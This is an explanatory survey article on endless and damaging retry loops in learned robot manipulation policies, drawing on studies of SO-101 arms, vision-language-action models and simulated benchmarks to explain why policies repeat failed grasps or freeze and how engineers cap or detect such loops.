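# Endless, escalating and damaging retry loops in learned robot manipulation

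## What is a retry loop, and how does a learned robot policy get into one?

A retry loop is a series of attempts at the same step of a task that makes no progress and that nothing in the system stops. An attempt is one try at a step such as a grasp, from the approach to success or failure. Retry loops occur in robot arms controlled by a learned policy, which is a program that turns camera images, joint readings and usually a written instruction into motion. The policy is learned mostly from recordings of people steering an arm. These arms often miss, for example when the gripper closes beside the object or a plug catches on the rim of its socket, and trying again is often sensible. Retrying becomes a problem when the task cannot be done in the present scene, when each try presses harder than the one before, or when each try breaks or shifts something.

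### A cube in a tray

A small, well-documented case comes from *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026). They assembled an SO-101, a six-motor arm of 3D-printed parts, and had it practise two tasks that undo each other. *Place* moves a cube from a taped square on the table into a tray, and *retrieve* brings it back, so in principle nobody has to reset the cube between attempts. The SO-101 costs about €225, compared with about €21,000 for ALOHA, a two-armed research robot, according to *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the open-source software library that supports the SO-101.

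A short program, the scheduler, chose each task based on the cube's position. If the cube was in the square, the scheduler ran *place*; if it was in the tray, *retrieve*; if it was anywhere else, the scheduler called for a person. The first unattended session lasted ten minutes. The arm succeeded in six of 11 attempts, completing two full cycles midway through. Late in the session, *retrieve* failed twice in a row from the same state. Each time, the gripper hovered 1 to 2 cm above the cube without coming down far enough to grasp it. Each attempt took 48 seconds and a full sweep of the arm. Because the cube was still in the tray, the scheduler selected *retrieve* again, and it would have kept selecting it because it had no other action for a cube in the tray.

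The arm failed only twice, and a third attempt might have worked. But the scheduler could have kept retrying forever, because its rule did not depend on how many attempts had already failed. Failed attempts took 242 of the session's 434 seconds of policy execution, or 56%. The fix is not obvious, since Telrandhe and Sharma later tried a limit of two consecutive failures on the same arm and it saved no robot time.

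### What runs when the arm moves

A robot like this has several programs stacked on top of one another, and a loop can form in more than one of them.

Telrandhe and Sharma used two policies on the SO-101, one per task. Both are action chunking transformers (ACT), fairly small neural networks that learn to copy demonstrations. The *place* policy learned from 43 demonstrations and the *retrieve* policy from 51, all performed by a person with a game controller. Neither policy takes a written instruction. Much current research concerns a larger kind of policy that does, the vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA starts from a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, and further training teaches it to output robot actions (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*). Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters, while each of the SO-101 policies has 52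 million. Despite their size and web knowledge, VLAs have the problem too. In *VLCP* (2026), failed runs of a VLA called VLA-0 typically stalled or repeated the same error, for instance grasping just behind the object each time.

A policy usually predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out before the policy predicts again. The SO-101's policies predicted 100 actions per chunk, or about six seconds of motion at that arm's pace. According to *SmolVLA* (2025), the robot typically executes the whole chunk before the policy receives a new observation. If the gripper closes on air early in a chunk, the robot still carries out the rest. Policies work this way partly because large models are slow. Kadam and Parsa list about six predictions a second for OpenVLA, a widely used open model, which is too few to steer an arm smoothly one action at a time. Some newer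 systems compute the next chunk while the current one is still running, which shortens the time the arm moves without new observations. Most VLAs also receive only the instruction and the current images and joint readings, so their input contains no record that the same grasp failed a minute ago.

The actions in a chunk are usually target positions, not forces. A low-level controller, which runs much faster than the policy, converts them into motor effort. In *Multi-Resolution Tactile Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the policy sets a target for the hand 15 times a second, and an impedance controller runs 1,000 times a second to follow it. An impedance controller makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to the target, so the further the arm lags behind, the harder it is pulled. If something blocks the arm, even a target slightly further down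 makes the arm push against the obstacle. The SO-101 has a simpler arrangement. Its motors run in position control mode, according to LeRobot's page for the nearly identical *SO-100*, and each one drives towards the angle it receives.

In research, a trial that is going nowhere nearly always ends at an episode cap, a limit on time or steps. Telrandhe and Sharma set theirs at 800 steps, about 48 seconds. Researchers choose these limits largely for convenience. Landeg and Tambe (2026) note in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* that LeRobot's default caps for LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, are just above the length of the longest training demonstration, with as few as 15 steps to spare on the suite of long tasks. A robot that fumbles once under such a cap has almost no time to recover, and if it fails, the results don't distinguish it from a robot that would have fumbled forever.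 Doubling the cap on the long tasks raised success by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points across three VLAs, so most of the failures were not simply due to lack of time.

The SO-101 case shows another weakness of the cap. The cap would have ended each attempt at 48 seconds, but the loop would have continued because an outer program started the next attempt.

That outer program can be simple. On the SO-101 it consisted of the scheduler, a detector that located the cube in a webcam image, and a routine that returned the arm to its home pose between attempts. Without that routine, the *place* policy failed five times out of five, because each attempt began wherever the last one had ended, while every demonstration had begun from the home pose. In more ambitious systems the outer program is itself a large model. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026)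 describes the common pattern as a single algorithm. A planner, usually a vision-language model, looks at the scene and issues an instruction such as "pick up the banana". The policy then acts on that instruction until some condition returns control to the planner, which issues the next one. The condition may be a fixed timer, a detector that judges whether the step has succeeded, or a duration that the planner predicted in advance. None of these conditions alone prevents the planner from issuing the same instruction again.

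### The inner loop and the outer loop

A robot can try again in two places. In the inner loop, the policy re-approaches the object within a single run, with no new command from outside. In the outer loop, a scheduler or planner detects that a step has failed and reissues it. The hovering arm had trouble in both loops. The policy stalled above the cube for the whole attempt, and then the scheduler ordered the attempt again.

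The distinction is easy to lose because one loop can run inside the other. In *ChunkAct* (2026), a planner can call a ready-made routine for moving an object, which makes up to four grasp attempts before reporting failure. If the routine fails three times, the planner records three failures, but the gripper may have made twelve attempts. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) has the same structure. It allows at most 11 calls to its planning model per trial, but this does not limit the retries inside a single movement routine, because they do not call the model.

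An outer loop has the advantage that it can change something between attempts. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a vision-language model in charge of an unmodified VLA. By default, the model checks progress after every eight seconds of motion. If the current step has stalled, it rewords the instruction, and after two verified physical failures it may move the arm itself for a limited number of steps before handing control back. In one simulated kitchen, the robot had to put a tool for peeling a cucumber on the cutting board. The grasp stalled with the peeler still in the drawer, so the model changed the instruction to specify "the green-handled peeler", but the policy delivered a knife. The model then steered the gripper to the peeler, and the policy finished the task.

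Changing something between attempts helps only if the change affects the cause of the failure. In *CarryOn* (2026), an outer program suspends the VLA after a failed grasp and runs a separate recovery routine, which tries one way of gripping the object and then another. In three failed recoveries of a sauce bottle, the routine made six grasp attempts. It varied the grip but aimed for the same wrong height of 66 mm each time, and every descent jammed between 109 and 113 mm. After a failed recovery, the program requests that the VLA resume with the original instruction and the remaining budget, so the whole sequence can repeat.

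Planners built on language models can also get into retry loops. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) tested a language model on a lockbox, a puzzle in which joints have to move in the right order. When a joint doesn't move, the scene stays the same, so the model receives the same observation as before and has no new information that might lead it to a different choice. Trials with more repeated action sequences succeeded less often. Loops were less common when the observations contained some random error.

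Not every failure leads a policy to retry. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a policy that missed a black bowl and then carried its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate, as though it were holding the bowl. The policy did not notice the failure, and on its own such an episode ends quickly. But if an outer program detects that the bowl is still on the table and runs the policy again each time, the result is a retry loop, even though the policy itself never retries.

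### Persistence that pays, and four hazards

Retrying can still help. In *Dr. Grasp-RL* (2026), a robot hand had 20 seconds to grasp an object, and its policy carried on from wherever a failed grasp had left things. In tests without an arm, about 12% of one policy's successes and 15% of another's came only after a retry. Outer-loop retries can help more. In *FAR*, Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026) allowed a policy up to five attempts, returning the arm to its start pose each time but leaving the objects where they were. Average success across six simulated tasks rose from 47.0% to 59.1%, but the gain varied widely by task. Success rose from 46.7% to 80.7% on a door-opening task, but only from 36.0% to 37.3% on a cube-poking task. Hao and colleagues' explanation is that a failure often leaves the robot in a state that the demonstrations barely cover, where running the same policy again tends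 to repeat the same mistake.

When persistence goes wrong, it does so in four ways that are worth keeping apart.

The SO-101 case is a pure example of an endless loop. The gripper hung in the air above the cube, so it didn't press on or move anything. The robot lost only time that it could have spent on something else.

Force or speed can rise within a single attempt, without any retries. Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, recorded the force at a robot arm's wrist as it inserted plugs and keys. When a plug was slightly out of line with the socket, it pressed against the rim, and the force climbed and then levelled off at a high value. In a failed key insertion, the arm did not recognise that the key was fully inserted and kept pushing. A 60-second limit kept the trials from running endlessly but did not limit the force.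 Speed rises when an obstruction suddenly gives way and the arm accelerates toward its target.

Repeated attempts can damage a robot even when no single attempt looks alarming, because motors heat up and gears wear. LeRobot's *SO-101* settings limit the gripper to half its maximum torque to prevent burnout. It is hard to say how much wear each additional attempt causes. Telrandhe and Sharma use the total movement of all the joints as a proxy, but they have not yet checked it against motor current or temperature.

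The last hazard is that failed attempts can disturb the scene. A grasp that closes short or off-centre sometimes nudges the object, as happened in *VLCP* during runs of near-misses. Landeg and Tambe's recovery method can retrace the arm's path, but it cannot put the object back, because that is a separate manipulation problem. In later sessions on the SO-101, cubes ended up out of the arm's reach, and a person needed 130 seconds for one of the repairs. In that case the scheduler followed its rule and called for help because the cube was outside both the square and the tray, so the robot did not retry endlessly.

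The hazards can therefore occur separately, but one can also lead to another. For example, if the arm nudges a cube against a wall, a feasible grasp may become infeasible, and an arm that keeps trying may then press against the wall.

Engineers have four main remedies, which they often combine. They can limit the robot's force and speed, or set a retry budget, which caps attempts, time, wear or some other quantity. They can also add a give-up criterion, which ends the attempts once further ones look futile or not worthwhile, and handover, in which the robot stops and passes the decision or the controls to a person. In *A Physical Agentic Loop for Language-Guided Grasping with Execution-State Monitoring* (2026), a robot whose gripper closes without grasping anything tries again until its retry budget runs out, then asks the user what to do. A slip or a stall ends the trial by default.

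## Why does a policy not stop when the task cannot be done?

Engineers have to add these remedies because an ordinary learned policy outputs more motion every time it runs and has no output that means "this can't be done". It lacks such an output mainly because of what the training data leave out.

### What the demonstrations leave out

Most robot policies learn by imitation. Training takes a recorded moment (the camera images, the joint readings and usually the instruction) and adjusts the policy so that its output comes closer to what the person steering the arm did next. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that every training input comes with a demonstrated action, and that every demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete. The data therefore contain no example in which the right response is to hold still,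 and none in which someone tries a stuck lid four times and then leaves it alone. After training, the policy produces an action chunk for any input, including an instruction that the robot cannot carry out.

Failed attempts are scarce in the data too. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a 2025 competition in simulated housework, supplied 10,000 demonstrations of 50 tasks. When a human operator failed at a step, the simulator went back to the start of that step, according to the winning team's report, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025). The recordings therefore show only successes, and a policy trained on them learns little about what to do after a missed grasp, or after several in a row.

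Demonstrations do contain some stillness, because people pause, but many developers delete the pauses because training on them can make a policy freeze. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) recounts that OpenVLA froze in tests until its developers filtered out near-zero actions. Physical Intelligence does similar filtering in openpi, the code for its π family of VLAs, when it trains on DROID, a large collection of real-robot recordings. According to a note in the code, in openpi's *make new droid idle filter default* (2025), the filter keeps at most seven motionless frames in a row and most policies for the DROID robot execute eight actions from each chunk, so a policy trained on the filtered data should not get stuck outputting one motionless chunk after another.

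Deleting pauses from the demonstrations removes most of the remaining examples of an arm standing still for any reason. It doesn't remove examples of giving up, because an operator who hesitates before a hard grasp is about to continue.

### Six policies and an empty instruction

Jang and colleagues at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) measured how readily policies move when they have no task to do. They tested six checkpoints, which are saved versions of trained models: NVIDIA's release of GR00T N1.7, a version of GR00T N1.7 that ETRI had trained further, π0.5, SmolVLA, Fast-WAM and Evo-1.

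The tests took place in LIBERO-Goal, a simulated kitchen with ten tasks, such as turning on the stove or putting a bowl on a plate. The robot can do any of the ten from any starting state. Jang and colleagues tested each instruction from the same 200 starting states, with the same random seeds, so any difference between two runs from the same state came from the instruction.

Some instructions named a real task, either the original one, sometimes paraphrased, or a different one in the same kitchen. Others gave the robot nothing to do, such as an empty string, "do something", "xxx" and unrelated remarks like "the sky is blue". A third group looked like ordinary instructions but named an object that wasn't there ("open the refrigerator door") or an action the robot couldn't perform ("eat the cream cheese", "paint the cabinet red").

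Jang and colleagues counted an episode as a "non-start" only if the robot completed no task, its fingers touched no object or fixture, and its hand stayed within 5 cm of where it began. A non-start was the right response to everything except a real task. The distance rule matters because an arm can move around without touching anything. When told to "do something", SmolVLA did this in 153 of 200 episodes, typically moving 42 cm.

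When given an empty instruction, the six checkpoints started acting in all 1,200 episodes. Five of them often completed a task that nobody had requested. The sixth, SmolVLA, rarely completed anything, but it touched the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes. The most frequent behaviour varied by checkpoint. π0.5 most often put the bowl on the plate, and NVIDIA's GR00T most often put the bowl on top of the cabinet.

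| Checkpoint | Success with the original instruction | Completed some task with an empty instruction | Non-starts with the gate, when no task was given | Success with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA) | 96.0% | 43.5% | 99–100% | 97.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 (ETRI) | 92.5% | 63.0% | 98.5–100% | 91.5% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 66–100% | 73.5% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
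| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 96–100% | 95.5% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 100% | 87.5% |

(The last two columns concern a safeguard, the gate, described below.)

Jang and colleagues' tests with impossible instructions, such as to eat the cream cheese or paint the cabinet, come closest to the subject of retry loops. The two GR00T checkpoints held still in none of 400 episodes. ETRI's version completed some other task in 61% of its episodes and NVIDIA's in 73%. When the instruction named an absent object, ETRI's version still always started a task, and it completed one 63.5% of the time.

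The instruction affected which task the robot did under these policies, but not whether it moved. When the instruction named a different task in the same kitchen, the two GR00T checkpoints did that task in 92% and 96% of episodes.

### Three ways to keep the arm still

The simplest safeguard was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. It never kept any checkpoint from starting. In three checkpoints it increased the number of unrequested tasks, and SmolVLA's success rate on ordinary instructions fell from 75.5% to 1%. Jang and colleagues conclude that the policies processed the sentence as part of a task description, not as a condition for moving.

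The second safeguard, the gate, works outside the policy. At the start of an episode, it requests two action chunks for the same camera images and random seed, one with the real instruction and one with an empty string. If the chunks are nearly the same, the instruction has had no real effect, and the gate holds the arm still for the whole episode. Because these policies give slightly different chunks each time even for the same instruction, Jang and colleagues measured that variation for each checkpoint and set the threshold for "nearly the same" so that 95% of the variation fell below it.

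For ETRI's GR00T, the threshold was 1.18. The typical distance from the empty-string chunk was 0.23 for "do something", 0.18 for "xxx" and 2.67 for a real task, so the gate could separate them easily. The gate worked for five of the six checkpoints, where it wrongly blocked at most 5% of real tasks. It failed with π0.5, blocking 22% of real tasks and letting 34% of the "xxx" episodes through. The gate experiments did not include the impossible instructions. Those might well pass, since the gate tests whether the words change the motion, not whether the robot can do what they describe.

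The third approach was to add the missing training data. Jang and colleagues retrained GR00T three times with different random seeds. In about 15% of the training samples, they replaced the instruction with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and made holding still the correct action. In 1,800 episodes with no real task, the policies completed nothing and almost never touched anything. Their success on ordinary tasks did not fall, but they were less reliable at keeping the arm in place. One policy did so in 87.5% to 100% of episodes, depending on the input, but another did so in only 1% to 57%, because tiny motions added up over 300 steps.

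The new training also did not help with infeasible tasks. When the instruction named an absent object, all three policies started moving every time and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes, about as often as without the extra training. They had learned to hold still for text that doesn't look like an instruction. The added examples did not cover instructions that are infeasible because of the scene, such as when a plug doesn't fit its socket or the room has no refrigerator.

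The ETRI study examines how policies start tasks, not whether they stop after failures, so it does not measure retry loops. The kitchen always offered ten other tasks, so a robot given an impossible instruction had something else to do, unlike a robot with one plug and one blocked socket. The study used a single simulated kitchen layout, and the two checkpoints that received the impossible actions share an architecture.

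At the start of a task, only 11% of pairs of chunks for different instructions differed by less than the gate's threshold. By step 75, when the robot had usually touched something, 95% did. By then, the current scene largely determined the motion. A gate of this kind could not interrupt a retry loop halfway through without also blocking normal work.

### Not noticing that the task is done

Some policies do not stop even after they succeed. *From Knowing to Doing Precisely* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes VLAs that finish a task but keep moving until the step limit, so the trial counts as a failure. The researchers added a program that compares the current camera image with stored images of earlier successes and stops the robot when one is similar enough. On one set of simulated tasks, this program alone raised OpenVLA's success rate from 83.2% to 85.6%. The small gain suggests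 that most of OpenVLA's failures there had other causes.

A policy can also make the opposite error, which *ReViP* (2026) calls false completion. It stops, or moves on to the next part of the task, although the goal is unmet. The policy never declares that it has finished, so *ReViP* infers completion when the actions have stopped changing much.

A developer can add a completion estimate to a policy that lacks one. *SEES* (2026) attaches to a VLA a small network that estimates at each action whether the current subtask is complete. The training labels come from the last frame of each demonstration. In an audit of 243 attempts, the network's estimates of the outcome were better than those of a separate vision-language model, but the audit did not test whether robots complete more tasks with the network.

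Both additions can end a task that has succeeded, but they don't help much with one that cannot succeed, because they learn from pictures of success and no such picture occurs when the socket is blocked. The robot would carry on until something else ended the trial.

### Retrying that nobody demonstrated

Surprisingly, policies can retry even when the demonstrations contain no failures. After training on 22 household tasks, the robot in another BEHAVIOR entry, which scored only 1.78%, would back away from a failed grasp, turn and try again. No demonstration had shown this, according to *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an informal account by a member of the team. It does not report how often these retries happened.

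Larchenko and colleagues saw something similar. Their models trained on a single task showed no recovery behaviour, while the same architecture trained on all 50 tasks did, for example by picking up objects it had dropped. They suspect that varied tasks expose the model to a wider range of situations. A simple mechanism would fit both accounts. Once the arm has backed away, the scene looks much like the beginning of an ordinary approach, and the training data contains thousands of those, so the policy may be repeating a first attempt rather than making a second one. That would also explain why a policy can retry without any tendency to give up, since its training data has no examples of giving up.

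When the winning team's robot missed a grasp, it usually got stuck with its gripper closed, because the demonstrations almost never showed a closed gripper reopening at that stage. After training on 50 tasks, the robot reopened it only in rare cases. The team therefore added a rule that fully opens the gripper if it is closed at a stage where it was never closed in the demonstrations. This roughly doubled success on selected tasks where missed grasps were common.

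### Policies that freeze

A policy trained without examples of giving up may freeze partway through a task instead of looping. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab ran more than 300 informal trials of a version of π0 on a real arm, mostly in a kitchen. *Evaluating π₀ in the Wild* reports that freezing was a common failure. Told to open a drawer, the robot reached out, took hold of the handle and stopped.

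GRASP Lab's explanation is that nothing is moving in most training frames that show a hand on a handle. The policy outputs the most common action for what the cameras show, which here is no action. On advice from Physical Intelligence, GRASP Lab suggests adding some randomness so that the policy occasionally picks a less common action and starts to pull. GRASP Lab also lists other causes, including unfamiliar instructions and outputs that the software could not decode and so replaced with no motion.

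The same policy did not reliably freeze when given a bad instruction. Given "xxx", it repeatedly reached for blocks, and given a long string of gibberish, it picked up marker pens, which are common in its training data. This happened on a real robot and agrees with the ETRI results.

According to openpi's *Training on DROID*, the company filtered long idle stretches out of the training data for all of its models for this robot. If so, many of the idle frames that GRASP Lab blames were not in that data, although short pauses would have remained. GRASP Lab's explanation may still be right, but it needs a direct test.

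Cowling ran such a test on a different policy and an SO-101 arm. In the demonstrations, the operator typically waited 2.8 seconds before moving. Diffusion Policy, a network that learns to turn random noise into motion, hardly ever started after training on these recordings. When Cowling cut the delay from the same demonstrations and retrained the policy, the failure disappeared. This is strong evidence that idle frames can cause freezing, at least at the start of a task.

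But idle frames alone aren't enough to keep a policy from starting. ACT learned from the same uncut demonstrations and, with 100 of them, succeeded in 37 of 40 episodes. Chunk length may be one reason. ACT executed 100 actions at a time, or 3.3 seconds of recorded motion, long enough to get past the delay. Diffusion Policy executed 24 actions, or 0.8 seconds, after which the scene looked exactly as before. SmolVLA, with 50 actions, fell in between and never started in 47% of episodes. However, π0.5 also executed 50 and had no such trouble, so chunk length can't be the full explanation.

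Pauses in the middle of a task have a similar effect. People slow down just before a difficult movement, and Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* that a policy can turn this brief pause into an indefinite one. Filtering out the pauses can make the policy less precise, so the researchers kept them and wrote a program that detects when the robot has stalled and nudges it back towards its starting pose. When a real robot stalled while plugging in a connector, the program lifted the arm by 5 cm and then let the policy continue, which raised the success rate by 15 to 35 percentage points.

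### Freezing or looping

Lack of memory contributes to both problems. In one BEHAVIOR task, a robot lifting a radio looks almost the same as a robot putting it back, so Larchenko and colleagues had to add a program that tracked the current stage. A policy that receives only the current observation cannot count its failures. But memory alone would not make it stop, because even with a record of five failed grasps, the policy would still need to learn to stop after that many, and ordinary demonstrations do not teach that.

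Whether a robot freezes or loops after a failure seems to depend mostly on what the demonstrations showed in similar scenes. If the gripper is open and the object is still there, the scene resembles the start of an approach, and the robot tries again. If the scene resembles a pause, or a state the demonstrations never left, such as a gripper closed on air, the robot tends to freeze. Randomness and chunk length then affect whether the robot gets out of the freeze or loop. No single experiment has compared all of these conditions, so this is an inference from several partial results.

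The two outcomes are also easy to convert into each other. The rule that reopens the gripper and the nudge that lifts the arm both turn a freeze into another attempt, which is useful when that attempt might succeed. If the object is too wide for the gripper or the connector doesn't fit, the same fix produces a retry loop unless something limits how often it can run. A scheduler can also produce a retry loop, as it did with the hovering SO-101.

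A frozen robot's policy is therefore still running, and a small change in the image or a different random sample can set the arm moving again. GRASP Lab warns users that a robot that seems to have stopped may suddenly continue.

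## How often do policies loop, and how often does trying again work?

Failed trials often contain repeated attempts, and most missed steps are never corrected. Exact rates are hard to give because researchers count loops and recoveries differently and usually stop the robot before a loop gets long.

### Loops in nearly every failed trial

The most direct figures come from the SO-101, the same cheap arm that hovered above the cube. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested ACT and three VLAs (SmolVLA, Wall-X and π0.5) on this arm. The tasks were to move a pen from left to right, insert a pen into a holder, pack several snacks into a box, and put a pink block on a plate while removing the other objects. Each policy learned from 100 demonstrations per task and then ran 20 trials of each task, for 320 trials in total.

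Yu and Qiu recorded a "repetition loop" when the robot repeated actions, or moved back and forth, without meaningful progress. They counted a recovery when a policy returned to a workable state after a failure and continued without help.

| Policy | Successful trials (of 80) | Failed trials marked as loops | Recoveries from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 27 | 49 of 53 (92%) | 2 of 31 (6.5%) |
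| SmolVLA | 26 | 51 of 54 (94%) | 1 of 31 (3.2%) |
| Wall-X | 41 | 39 of 39 (100%) | 8 of 39 (20.5%) |
| π0.5 | 45 | 32 of 35 (91%) | 8 of 26 (30.8%) |

Yu and Qiu's results include 489 labels for 181 failed trials across the four policies, an average of 2.7 per trial, although they describe giving each failed trial a single label for its dominant cause. For ACT, 94% of failed trials are labelled as an unstable grasp, 92% as a loop, 98% as a state mismatch (the robot carries on as though a failed step had worked) and 15% as misalignment.

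The loop figures of 91% to 100% therefore mean only that some repetition occurred in nearly all the failures, not that loops caused nearly all of them. The loop label also goes almost perfectly with the label for an unstable grasp. Each appears 171 times, and their counts are identical in 12 of the 16 combinations of policy and task and differ by one in the other four. The simplest explanation is that a robot that missed its grasp and tried again received both labels. The definition sets no minimum number of repeats, so one extra try may have been enough. The benchmark doesn't count the narrower category of retry loops that would never have ended.

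### How many attempts a failed trial contains

In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) trained a second action generator on a VLA's failures, so that the policy could steer away from the motions this generator predicts. To find out what had gone wrong, they divided 150 randomly chosen failed trials into 424 video segments at the level of single attempts, which suggests roughly three attempts per failed trial on average. A vision-language model labelled the segments, and people corrected the labels.

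That works out at 2.8 segments per failed trial. The published breakdown lists 267 failed grasps (63%), 96 cases in which the robot attempted nothing (23%), and smaller numbers of other errors, such as handling the wrong object or letting go too early. All 424 cases are described as failed episodes with one root cause each, which can't be right if there were only 150 episodes, so the counts are almost certainly of segments. A trial with five missed grasps would then count five times, and the 63% would be a share of segments, not of trials. Excluding the 96 idle segments leaves 328 attempts, or about 2.2 per failed trial, and 81% of those failed at the grasp.

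If failed trials on the SO-101 were similar, many of Yu and Qiu's loops would be only two or three tries long. This is only a guess, because the robots and tasks were different and an average of 2.2 could include a few trials with very many attempts.

### How often a retry works

The four policies on the SO-101 recovered from 19 of 127 failures, or 15%. Recovery varied considerably by task. The policies recovered from 11 of 62 failures when packing snacks but only 1 of 39 when sorting blocks by colour, a task that no policy completed in more than 10% of trials. With so few recoveries, π0.5's lead over Wall-X could easily be due to chance. The gap between those two and the other two policies is more convincing.

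Even 15% may be too high. Yu and Qiu define the denominator as all failure events, so each of the 181 failed trials should contribute at least one, but they count only 127 events. ACT, for example, failed all 20 of its colour-sorting trials, but the count includes only seven opportunities to recover. Perhaps the evaluators left out failures that looked hopeless. If every failed trial had contributed one unrecovered failure, the overall rate would be below 10%.

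Recoveries were few, but they made a difference to the better policies. The results table lists them as "recovered successes", which suggests that those trials succeeded. If so, five of Wall-X's six successful packing trials included a recovery, as did six of π0.5's 11. A rule that stopped the robot at its first mistake would have prevented most of those successes.

*VLCP* provides another estimate, from a simulation that makes the task easier by giving the robot the exact positions of the objects. Its policy is a short program that a vision-language model writes and then rewrites every 50 steps after looking at new images. A trial lasts 500 steps, so the model has about ten chances to change its approach. Even with this help, 55 of 75 pick-and-place trials contained a failed grasp, in which the gripper closed near the object but the object stayed on the surface. In 15 of the 55 (27.3%),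 a later version of the program lifted the object. In the other 40, the robot never got hold of it before time ran out.

After lifting the object, the robot still has to put it in the right place to succeed. Recovery was also slow, taking a median of three rewrites after the miss, or 150 steps, which is 30% of the trial. On a real robot, those three rewrites would add about a minute of waiting, since the model typically needed 18.8 seconds for each.

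For comparison, *VLCP* uses an open-loop version in which the model writes the program once and never revises it. This version's recovery rate is zero by definition, because a recovery requires a later version of the program. The original program still reads the object's position at every step, so in principle it could contain its own instructions for a second try.

The experiment measured success, with one trial on each of 57 tasks. The model completed 20 tasks (35.1%) with rewriting and 2 (3.5%) without. Recovery probably explains only part of this gap, because rewriting also lets the model write the program one phase at a time, whereas the open-loop version has to get the whole task right in advance.

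A similar rate follows from Hao and colleagues' simulated tasks, where allowing up to five attempts rescued about 23% of the trials that would otherwise have failed. The three rates (15%, 27% and 23%) measure slightly different things, but in all three, retrying worked in a minority of cases. None shows whether a fourth attempt is as likely to work as a second, which matters for deciding when to stop.

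### Teaching a policy to recover

Recovery rates depend partly on the training data. Zheng and colleagues used a motion planner to work out a correction for each failed run, then added the corrected runs to the training data. In one comparison, they kept the total at 1,500 runs but replaced half of the ordinary successes with corrected failures. Success rates rose from 60.0% to 82.5% on pulling a cube to a target, from 39.3% to 46.0% on a longer task with two objects, and from 71.3% to 74.0% on stacking cubes. These rates are for whole trials, so some of the gain may come from fewer first mistakes rather than better retries.

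Training on recovery examples did not solve the problem in one factory. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to pack accessory bags at a Siemens plant in Erlangen, Germany. One arm had to pick a transparent bag from a pile and insert it into a cardboard package beside the main product, and a second arm pressed the bag flat. Of the 2,535 demonstrations, 242 showed recoveries from failed grasps, picking up several bags at once, and poor placement.

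The final success rate was still lower than Zhu and colleagues wanted. Their picture sequences of common failures include recovery attempts that failed, but they do not report how many. One possible reason for the failures is that an operator made the recovery examples by steering the robot into a failed state and then out of it. Zhu and colleagues note that such states may differ from the ones the policy gets into by itself. They recommend letting the policy run until it fails and then having a person take over.

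### Why endless loops go uncounted

Experiments cap the length of each trial, so their results can't show whether a loop would be endless. The Siemens team allowed one minute per bag, and *PEAfowl* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) allowed two minutes for tasks with a two-armed robot. If the robot is still retrying when time runs out, the trial counts as a failure, and nobody learns whether another attempt would have worked or the robot would have kept retrying indefinitely. Statisticians call such data censored, meaning that the true duration is known only to exceed the limit. When Landeg and Tambe doubled their caps, few additional trials succeeded, but those that still failed may have involved a frozen arm or a dropped object rather than a loop.

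Fan and colleagues score each trial only as a success or a failure, which leaves out much of what the robot did. Their policy has no failure detector, but it may try again after a missed grasp if the object is still visible and within reach. A trial counts as a failure whether the robot runs past two minutes or needs a person's help. The robot failed 19 of 60 real-world trials. The policy ran about once a second, so a trial that timed out would contain about 120 predictions.

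Labels can hide loops even when researchers investigate the causes of failure. *ProgVLA* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists eight timeouts among 32 failures of a real arm. Typically, the gripper had closed firmly on an object, the policy had commanded it to open, and the fingers had not finished opening when time ran out. A retry loop would also have been counted as a timeout, although it is a different problem. The paper suggests longer time limits, which would help a slow gripper but would only prolong a loop.

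The Siemens categories give the type of error but not how often it happened within an episode. "Poor or failed grasps" accounts for 15% of failed episodes, and it would cover a robot that missed a bag once as well as one that kept missing for the whole minute. *Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026), another study on the SO-101, assigned each failed trial one primary cause and kept any further problems as secondary notes. Repetition will seldom be the primary cause under such a rule, because something else, such as a misjudged height, usually made the first attempt fail. If Yu and Qiu had really used one label per trial, many of the trials behind their 171 loop marks might have been labelled only as unstable grasps, which also received 171 marks.

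Resetting the scene also prevents loops that continue from one episode to the next. After each episode, the Siemens team removed the bag the robot had been trying to pack, whether or not it had succeeded, so the next episode began with a different bag. This is a sensible way to test a policy, but it rules out an outer loop like the one Telrandhe and Sharma saw, which they found only because they left the cube in place between attempts.

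Benchmarks also consist mostly of feasible tasks, whereas a retry loop is most likely to be endless when the task is infeasible. *Spa-Bench* is a partial exception. In some of its scenes, nothing matches the instruction, for example because no object is in the requested state or the requested position in a row doesn't exist, so the robot should stay still. Tien-Smith and colleagues ran 180 such trials with three policies (π0.5, MolmoAct2 and a version of GR00T N1.7), and the robot stayed still in three trials. This confirms on a real arm what Jang and colleagues found in simulation. But the score depends only on whether the robot moved, so it doesn't measure how long the robot kept trying.

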